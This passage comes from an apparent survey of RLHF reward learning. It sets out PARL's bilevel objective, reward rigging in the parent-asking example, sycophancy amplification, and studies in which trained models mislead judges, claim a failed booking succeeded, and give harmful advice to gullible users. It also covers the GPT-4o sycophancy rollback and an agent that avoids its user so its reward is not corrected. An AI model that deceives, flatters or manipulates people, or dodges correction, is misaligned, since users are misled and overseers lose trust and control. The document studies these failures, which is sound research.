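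Restarting also brings the process closer to the theory, which assumes that using the same model always produces the same data. A policy that continues from its predecessor depends on every reward model it has trained on, so the latest one alone doesn't determine its behaviour. Joint learning has this dependence too, but Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model after every 64 choices, so the policy had much less time to exploit any one version than 6,000 training steps would allow.

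The study doesn't show that the reward model reached a stable point. It ran only four rounds, and scores can level off while the reward model is still changing. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two sets of scores, because similar averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the distributions moved apart again when the policy drifted far from the original model.

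### Accounting for how the policy will respond

Ordinary joint learning treats the latest comparisons as fixed data when it updates the reward model. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, argue that this is the wrong objective, because changing the reward model also changes the policy and therefore the comparisons. They treat training as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

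$$\max_{\phi}\ G(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau_0,\tau_1\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\big[\ell_\phi(\tau_0,\tau_1,y)\big],\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\max_\theta V(\phi,\theta).$$

The inner problem is to find the policy parameters $\theta^*(\phi)$ with the highest expected return $V$ under the current reward, and the outer problem is to choose the reward parameters $\phi$. The term $\ell_\phi$ is the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice $y$ between clips $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$, so higher is better. In performative prediction terms, the goal of this objective is an optimal reward model, whereas the goal of ordinary retraining is a stable one.

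The expectation is a sum over possible comparisons, each weighted by its probability $\rho$. Both $\ell_\phi$ and $\rho$ depend on $\phi$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\phi G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \ell_\phi\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\phi\,\nabla_\phi\log\rho\big].$$

The first is the usual update, which improves predictions on the current comparisons. The second is new and accounts for how the comparisons themselves will change. The reward model doesn't affect the laws of the environment or how a person judges a given pair, so only the policy's action probabilities contribute to $\nabla_\phi\log\rho$. By the chain rule, each contribution is

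$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a\mid s)=\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

It remains to find how the best policy changes with the reward. At the best policy, the slope $\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))$ is zero. It must stay zero as $\phi$ changes, so its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is also zero:

$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V+\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\,\nabla^2_\theta V=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}.$$

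For example, if $V=\phi\theta-\tfrac{c}{2}\theta^2$, the best $\theta$ is $\phi/c$. The formula gives $-1\times(-c)^{-1}=1/c$, which matches the derivative of $\phi/c$ with respect to $\phi$. When $c$ is small, the return is nearly flat around its peak, and a small change in the reward changes the policy a lot.

The derivation requires a unique best policy. If two policies tie, the best policy can jump from one to the other, and the derivative doesn't exist. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore assume uniqueness. They also assume that the return has nonzero curvature in every direction. They prove that the average squared gradient of $G$ falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ updates, so training approaches a point where the objective is flat, though the reward there may not be the best one. The proof also assumes exact values for derivatives that a real system must estimate.

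Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, argue that one of these assumptions is stronger than anything established for reinforcement learning. They add a bonus for randomness, which guarantees a unique best policy and lets them calculate the extra term without second derivatives of the return. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) uses a penalty method to avoid differentiating the best policy. *SAIL* (2024) applies the bilevel idea to language models. Solving the original problem directly would take too much computation there, so *SAIL* develops a version that needs less.

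In the *PARL* experiments, a simulated judge compared clips of robots doing tasks such as walking, opening a door and pressing a button. Averaged over five runs, the new method earned higher true returns than PEBBLE and SURF. It needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task, but that doesn't necessarily mean it needed fewer human judgements. All the methods used the same learning settings, but the researchers limited the extra data SURF could generate and acknowledge that more would have improved its results. Their own method used first-order approximations, so the results don't directly test the exact gradient derived above.

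### Could this favour behaviour that is easy to judge?

The extra term rewards a change in $\phi$ if it leads to comparisons whose outcomes the reward model predicts well. One way to achieve this is to predict better. Another is to make the policy produce behaviour that people judge more predictably, whether or not the behaviour is good. If a person prefers the first clip of a pair with probability $q$ and the reward model predicts $p_\phi$, the objective separates into these two parts:

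$$G(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(q)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\phi)\big].$$

The first part is the uncertainty in people's own choices, which a reward model can reduce only by changing what people see. The second part measures the reward model's errors.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route that always succeeds or a risky one on which it falls half the time. People don't care which route it takes, but they prefer a success to a fall 95% of the time. The true reward leads the robot to take the safe route. All its clips are then equally good, so people choose between them at random and $G$ is at best −0.69. A false reward could score successes and falls on the risky route correctly but score the safe route far too low. The robot would then take the risky route, and half of the pairs would contain one success and one fall. The reward model would predict people's choices as well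 as possible, so $G$ would rise to −0.45. The error about the safe route wouldn't lower $G$, because nobody would see a clip of that route.

The false reward therefore scores better on the *PARL* objective than the true one, although the robot now falls half the time. Ordinary retraining could also get stuck at the false reward, since the comparisons never contradict it, but nothing pushes it there from the true reward. If the policy keeps some randomness, the *PARL* gradient does push away from the true reward, because a few more risky attempts make people's choices more predictable on average, while a small error in the reward model barely worsens its predictions at first.

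Chakraborty and colleagues present the extra term as a correction and don't discuss this risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the general problem, though not in connection with *PARL*. They say a model can lower its loss by learning, which means fitting current data better, or by steering, which means moving the data towards something easier to predict. The coin forecast of 83% is an example of steering. It happens because the objective rewards it, without any deliberate attempt to influence the data.

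The general *PARL* framework includes an optional penalty on the reward parameters, which could discourage some false rewards, but the version for human preferences omits it. The experiments are somewhat reassuring because the researchers measured success by the true return, which would have fallen if the policy had merely become easier to judge. They also checked one policy for reward hacking and found that it actually opened the door, while PEBBLE's policy got stuck. But the simulated judge used the same true reward that measured success, and none of the tasks offered an obvious choice between good behaviour and behaviour that is easy to judge. A direct test would train with and without the extra term on a task like the two routes, then compare the true return and how consistently people choose.

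## When the learner can influence the judgements it learns from

In *PARL*, the reward model can score better by changing what the policy does. The reverse is also possible: a policy can score better by changing what the reward model learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, argue that an agent has reason to do this if it learns its reward and maximises it at the same time. Their argument rests on five premises:

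1. The agent works out its reward function from its history, the record of its actions and of everything it has observed, including what people have told it.
2. Its actions affect that history. It can choose whom to ask, or whether to ask at all.
3. Some of the reward functions it might learn are easier to score well on than others.
4. It aims for a high score on whichever reward function it ends up with.
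5. It knows the learning process well enough to predict how its actions will affect the result.

If all five hold, the agent does best by steering its learning towards an easy reward function whenever the gain exceeds the cost. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R(h),$$

where $h$ is a complete history, $R(h)$ is the total that a reward function $R$ gives it, and $P(R\mid h)$ is the probability that the agent has learned $R$ by the end. The policy can raise this value by doing well on $R$ or by making a generous $R$ more likely.

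Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who wonders whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and takes the answer as final. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10, and the doctor one gives 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother to get the higher reward and learns nothing from her answer.

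The child would even sacrifice reward to do this. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. Asking her now yields 9, which is still more than the 1 from asking the father, although asking him would have been better by 1 whichever career was right.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the average reward function it expects to learn. Let

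$$e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

be the average of the possible reward functions after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected value

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger property. It means that facts about the environment determine the reward function, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. In symbols, there must be a fixed rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

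$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Whether the child's learning has these properties depends on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

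When the parents answer independently, asking either one gives a 50% chance of each career, so the child cannot shift the average. But in one environment the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of the banker reward, so $\eta$ has to assign that reward to this environment. If the child asks the father, $\eta$ has to assign the doctor reward to the same environment, and no fixed rule can do both.

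Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history, so the two processes have the same best policy. For the child with independent parents, the new process assigns $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ to the environment where both parents say "banker" and $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$ to the one where only the mother does. If she says "banker", these environments are equally likely, so the average reward function is $R_B$, as before.

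An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. One reward function gives 1 if white wins and the other gives 1 if black wins, and the agent normally gets the one that matches its side. Before the flip, it can take an action that swaps the reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns 1 when its own side loses. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap and then lose.

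By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process would lead the agent to play the same way. So an uninfluenceable process doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the reward its designers wanted.

### Needless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a small grid and trained agents on it with Q-learning, repeating each set-up 1,000 times. An agent could walk to the money, to a stethoscope or to either parent, with the father nearer than the mother. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent kept an even mixture of the two reward functions.

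The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared the standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose reward was whatever she would have said if asked.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
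| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and equally likely | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When the parents disagree, the standard agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it already knows, because the banker reward counts in full only once the answer is in its history. When both would say "doctor", asking would leave it with a reward of at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it can count the money at half its banker value, for a reward of 5 minus the penalty for one step. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because that saves two steps. Half the time he contradicts the mother, and the agent's true reward is then −0.3, which lowers the average from 5.2 to 2.45.

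These results show which policy is best when all five premises hold. The grid has only 36 states, so Q-learning can find that policy by trial and error. A network trained on human comparisons might never find an equivalent policy, even if one exists.

### The counterfactual remedy

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general method. Designers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, and the agent's reward is the one that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed it:

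$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

The agent's actual behaviour doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so this process is uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to an instruction in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward that someone will write there in an hour, it can write a reward there itself. If it must maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing its own message gives it no information about that reward.

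This requires the designers to choose the default policy well, because it determines whose answer counts. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, but a default of walking to the father would have made his answer the correct one. The designers also have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, and the agent has to estimate what people would have said in a situation that never occurred.

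The remedy also conflicts with the purpose of joint learning, which is to let people correct the reward when the agent does something unexpected. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". If the default is the untrained policy, the counterfactual reward is the one learned from people's judgements of that policy. This is offline reward learning, which led to the endless rallies in Pong.

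Feedback can also depend on the policy without anyone being misled, such as when trainers rate an action relative to the agent's recent behaviour. This also counts as influence under the formal definitions, so a system can be influenceable without being harmful.

### Does ordinary training reward influence?

The main objection to the argument concerns its fourth premise. In the usual training loop, the policy is not aiming at the reward function it will end up with. At each update it maximises

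$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat r_{\phi_t}(\tau)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a stretch of behaviour and the current reward parameters $\phi_t$ count as constants. If today's behaviour changes tomorrow's reward model, no term in the update credits the policy for it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this design current-reward-function optimisation and expects such an agent to have no interest in tampering with later reward functions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) recommends a version for agents that plan: they predict the results of each policy and evaluate them all by the current or original reward function.

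The design works less well for an agent that foresees how a new reward would change its later actions. Those actions would be mistakes by the standard of its current reward, so the agent has a reason to escape correction, even though it has no reason to rig its reward. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions*, such an agent avoids its user so that nobody changes its reward function, and it keeps gathering rocks.

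The algorithms used for joint learning, such as A2C, PPO and SAC, don't model their own future training, so they are unlikely to do either deliberately. The objection therefore succeeds against the argument as Armstrong and colleagues state it. But the learner could still influence the judgements in two other ways.

One way the learner can influence the judgements is through a person who takes part in the task. A chatbot's first message may affect what a user does next, and so how the user rates the rest of the conversation. If that rating counts towards the return for the first message, ordinary training gives the message full credit for influencing the user's rating.

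The other way does not require the learner to be rewarded for influencing judgements. Some behaviour looks better to a judge than it is. People approve of it, the next reward model scores it higher, and the policy produces more of it. Every update maximises the current reward, as in the objection. One example is the simulated hand from 2017 that only seemed to grasp its object.

### How a small bias grows

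Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far such selection can go. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with probability $p$ and corrects the user otherwise. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},$$

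where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses and $m_0$ is the average over its corrections.

Suppose judges prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, which under Bradley–Terry is a score difference of only 0.2. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 65% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 93% with $\beta=0.05$. A starting model that agrees only 1% of the time would reach 7% with $\beta=0.1$, so a model that strongly favours correction at the start has some protection.

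The formula treats the reward as fixed, but updating the reward model wouldn't help in this example. The judges would show the same 55% preference in new comparisons, so the reward model would learn the same difference again. The loop could converge while the judges were still misled.

To measure how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where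 agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and less common on the others. Selecting responses by reward was therefore enough on its own to change how often the model agreed with the user.

### More persuasive, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

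People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, while the share of outputs that were correct barely changed.

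| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the first model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

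*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what the model saw, and the reward models did not see the story at all. The trained policy could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward did not depend on the facts. In the paper's rerun, about 98% of the policy's answers were the same letter.

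They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the policy give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real judges often can't check everything. That is true of many judges, but it narrows the finding. Training favoured persuasion when the policy lacked the facts and the reward couldn't depend on them, and it favoured accuracy once both had access to the story. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often the corrected model would mislead people. The programming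 result is less affected, though the experiment's code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts. Its limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

### Learning from users' approval

A system can influence users more easily than paid judges, because it talks to the users who rate it. Users also judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes a learned reward more sycophantic, since a user who holds a false belief will reward a response that agrees with it.

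Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model directly on those ratings, without a reward model, and repeated the process over several rounds. In one task, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they approved of encouragement.

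The model also learned to treat users differently. In one experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and the text describing them suggested they were dependent or gullible. The trained model gave harmful advice to those users and sound advice to almost everyone else. It did not differ from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify users who reward harm, even when they are rare. Because the researchers programmed those users, the results don't tell us how many real people would reward harm. The harm didn't require long-term planning, since the conversations had only one or two turns. With up to ten turns, training became unstable and the model did no more harm.

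Ordinary politeness can also mislead a model that learns from users' replies. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model did shopping tasks and learned from simulated users' replies, which other software interpreted as success or failure. Some users gave up but thanked the model warmly for its effort. Three of the five runs learned from one to three such replies on the first night. Their exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, and at least 96% of what those runs learned came from failed attempts. The other two runs scored 55 and 57, compared with 62 for a version told the true outcome.

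### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and it says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The ratings are a likely cause, but no published experiment separates their effect from that of the other changes.

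OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on approval. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, and the automated tests looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. A trial that measures whether users like a model will not reveal that it has become sycophantic.

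### What can be done

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let poor behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should penalise advice that users come to regret. But a reward that covers a longer period also credits the policy for changing what users want, and Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training on long-term rewards improves.

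Once a system can change people's preferences, it is unclear which preferences it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible answers and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

Meta gives users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward comes from trained annotators, because users' reactions stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Models that predict a thumbs-up, or whether the user will continue the conversation, only help to select training examples. To catch over-optimisation, the team evaluates each version with a second preference model that doesn't supply the training reward. These measures protect the company's goal of engagement, but they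 don't show whether more engagement is good for users.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its original level is

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\ \beta\ln(m_1/m_0)\},$$

which is 0.2 in the example above. It requires software that can recognise both a false belief and agreement with it, and a policy could learn to exploit that software's mistakes. The researchers have not tested the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

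Filters can have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the error and began talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

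Giving the judge better information has worked more directly. The white lines that OpenAI added in 2017 made the simulated hand's trick visible, and access to the story gave the reward model a way to distinguish a correct answer from a persuasive one. In both cases, the judge could check a fact once it was visible. Flattery is harder to fix this way, because a user can see the whole response and still prefer it.

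## How joint learning compares with offline reward learning

Joint learning needs people throughout training and gives the learner more chances to influence their judgements. Offline reward learning avoids both problems, but its reward model learns only from behaviour from before the policy's training. The two approaches also differ in the quality of the final policy, the number of judgements they need, how useful the reward is for other policies, and cost and risk.

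Most experiments on policy quality test only whether it helps to train the policy on responses it has just written. Far fewer test whether it also helps to collect new preferences on those responses, because that requires people or a simulated judge to keep judging them during training.

### Fresh responses, old judgements

Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh responses. As in the over-optimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large model replaced the human judges. This model, with 11 billion parameters, relabelled four public sets of comparisons covering summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and chatbot conversations. The offline policy trained directly on the labelled pairs. For the online policy, a smaller preference model first learned from the same pairs, then stayed fixed while it picked the better of two responses that the policy had just written. Both policies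 had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, IPO, which resembles DPO but pushes the gap between two responses towards a fixed target.

No new judgements arrived in either case, so the "online" policy here is an example of offline reward learning.

The online policy did better on all four datasets. At the same divergence from the starting model, it generally won more often against a fixed reference policy, and its best win rate was higher. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline method but only one setting for the online method, so the tuning favoured the offline method. They then tested possible reasons for the gap.

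**Coverage.** An online policy trains on responses from many versions of itself, which may cover a wider range than a fixed dataset. To test whether this matters, the researchers saved all the responses and labels from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the same data in its original order would reproduce the online run exactly. The shuffled data helped little, except on the chatbot conversations, where the offline policy came close to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

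Offline learning might do worse because its fixed datasets contain poor responses. To test this, the researchers used fully trained online policies to write both responses in every pair, and the large judge labelled the pairs. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point.

An IPO policy, like a DPO policy, can be used to pick the preferred response in a pair. Preference models did this more accurately than policies of the same size. Among offline policies, those that picked more accurately did not write better responses. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they picked the winner in fewer than half of the original pairs, compared with 60–70% for offline policies.

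The researchers replaced IPO with a loss function that trains the policy only to imitate the winner of each pair. The gap remained on two datasets but largely disappeared on the chatbot conversations.

**Model size.** Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly but didn't close it.

The evidence against coverage as an explanation for the gap is weaker than the first test suggests. With the imitation loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, shuffled data also came closer to online performance on two of three tasks. So coverage fails to explain the gap mainly when small policies are trained with a contrastive loss. Shuffled data are still not a practical substitute for online training, because collecting them requires an online run.

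Offline training consistently worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, which meant the first updates used text the policy was likely to write. Tang and colleagues conclude that learning from the policy's own current responses is fundamentally important, but that an offline method can also benefit if someone keeps refreshing its data.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often the policy that writes the training responses has to be replaced with the latest one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and varied the number of updates between replacements. A fixed reward model ranked the responses to ordinary user requests, and a program checked answers to mathematics problems. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4, and the accuracy on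 a mathematics test.

| Responses come from | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| The starting model throughout | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| A policy refreshed every 100 updates | Not reported | 58.9% |
| A policy refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| The current policy | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Occasionally refreshing the responses captured nearly all the benefit. In this experiment, the same reward model or program judged the responses in every row, so the differences come from the age of the responses, not from better labels.

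Neither study shows what new judgements would add. Tang and colleagues found that the fixed preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, which suggests that new judgements could help. The loss of accuracy may also explain part of the over-optimisation they saw.

### When people judge the new responses

Ziegler and colleagues compared offline and online collection using judgements from real people. The offline version used only judgements of the original GPT-2's text, while the online version kept collecting judgements as the policy trained. Both times, people picked the best of four texts. The table shows how often a majority of three labellers preferred the online version's output when both versions used the same number of judgements.

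| Task | Judgements | Online preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vividly descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its table of results gives 64%. The researchers noticed that the offline summaries were often inaccurate.

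The advantage on summaries is evidence for joint learning, but not strong evidence. Results varied a lot between training runs, and human labelling made the runs too expensive to repeat. On Reddit posts, a policy trained online with 60,000 judgements won only 40% of comparisons against one trained with 30,000. If doubling the judgements can appear to make a policy worse, luck could also explain part of a 64% win rate.

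The labellers' judgements also had weaknesses. The online policies mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers found no false statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. But labellers preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers took this as a warning and suspected that some labellers were checking for copying because it was quick. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The same labelling company supplied both the training judgements and the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned the labellers' shortcuts would also have scored well.

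Ziegler and colleagues blamed online collection for part of this failure. Answers entered training almost immediately, so by the time anyone identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from their answers. The team recommended collecting answers in batches instead.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues followed that advice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the next OpenAI summarisation project. They sent large batches of comparisons to labellers, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and repeated the process. They call this "offline", though they collected data periodically and later batches included summaries from newer policies. The slower pace left time to train labellers, answer their questions in a shared chat room and monitor how often they agreed with the researchers. They agreed 77% of the time, about the same as the 73%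 among the researchers themselves. Both figures are for choices between two summaries, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 46%.

The resulting summaries were much better. Summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, changed the training algorithm and ran no joint version for comparison, so we can't conclude that batches produce better policies than joint learning. But their results show that a project can give up constant updating, spend the effort on better labels and still do very well.

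### Why a frozen reward can be good enough

In Pong, Christiano and colleagues found that a reward fitted only to early play led to endless rallies. InstructGPT's policy was also trained on a frozen reward, but that method worked well enough to become a standard one. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is one likely reason for the different results. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy trying varied responses and to keep those responses similar to the ones the reward model has seen.

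Suppose the starting model writes an odd response once in a million attempts, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 1 while everything else scores 0. Under the formula for the best penalised policy, a penalty of weight $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the trained policy writes it about 2% of the time. Halving the penalty weight to $\beta=0.05$ raises the factor to $e^{20}$, and the policy writes the response 99.8% of the time.

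A similar penalty could not have helped the Pong agent. It started out playing at random, so keeping it close to its starting point would have kept it incompetent. The penalty works for language models because they can already write a reasonable response before anyone judges them, and they can often make the improvement people want without moving far from where they started. The style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues fit this pattern. The researchers adjusted the penalty to hold the divergence at 6 units for descriptive text and 10 for positive text, and offline collection worked as well as online. They suggest that these tasks simply need very little data, and the two explanations may both be right.

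The summarisation policies also had a drift penalty, but people still preferred the ones trained online. The penalty reduces the need for new judgements without removing it. Language models also differ from the Pong agent in that their reward models start from a network already trained on text, which may help them generalise better from early judgements. No experiment has separated this effect from that of the penalty.

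### What theory adds about fixed comparisons

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from a puzzle. Fresh responses contain no new information about what people want, and passing a fixed set of judgements through a reward model can only lose information, so training the policy directly on the comparisons should do at least as well. They prove that training with a reward model and training directly give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum. This holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or what they cover.

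Training with a reward model usually works better than direct training. After experiments on summarisation, Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that recognising a good response is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward model can then fit the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that do well by some simple rule, while direct training searches a much larger set. If this is right, the advantage should shrink on tasks where writing a good response is about as easy as recognising one.

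Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, put numbers on a related case. Suppose the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of a response. With $n$ comparisons, the error of DPO is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to favour few features can bring it down to about

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}.$$

With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, the second figure is about 29 times smaller, ignoring constants. A reward model can make use of the reward's simple structure, but DPO distorts that structure by expressing the reward through the policy's probabilities.

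Shi and colleagues also compare fitting a reward first with DPO when data is unlimited but the models are too limited to be exactly right. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy can't represent ideal behaviour, fitting a reward first does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. In some cases, DPO still does worse even with fresh comparisons. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and DPO with fresh comparisons can outperform them both. The usual approach of fitting a reward first may therefore not be best for a project with a small reward model and a large policy.

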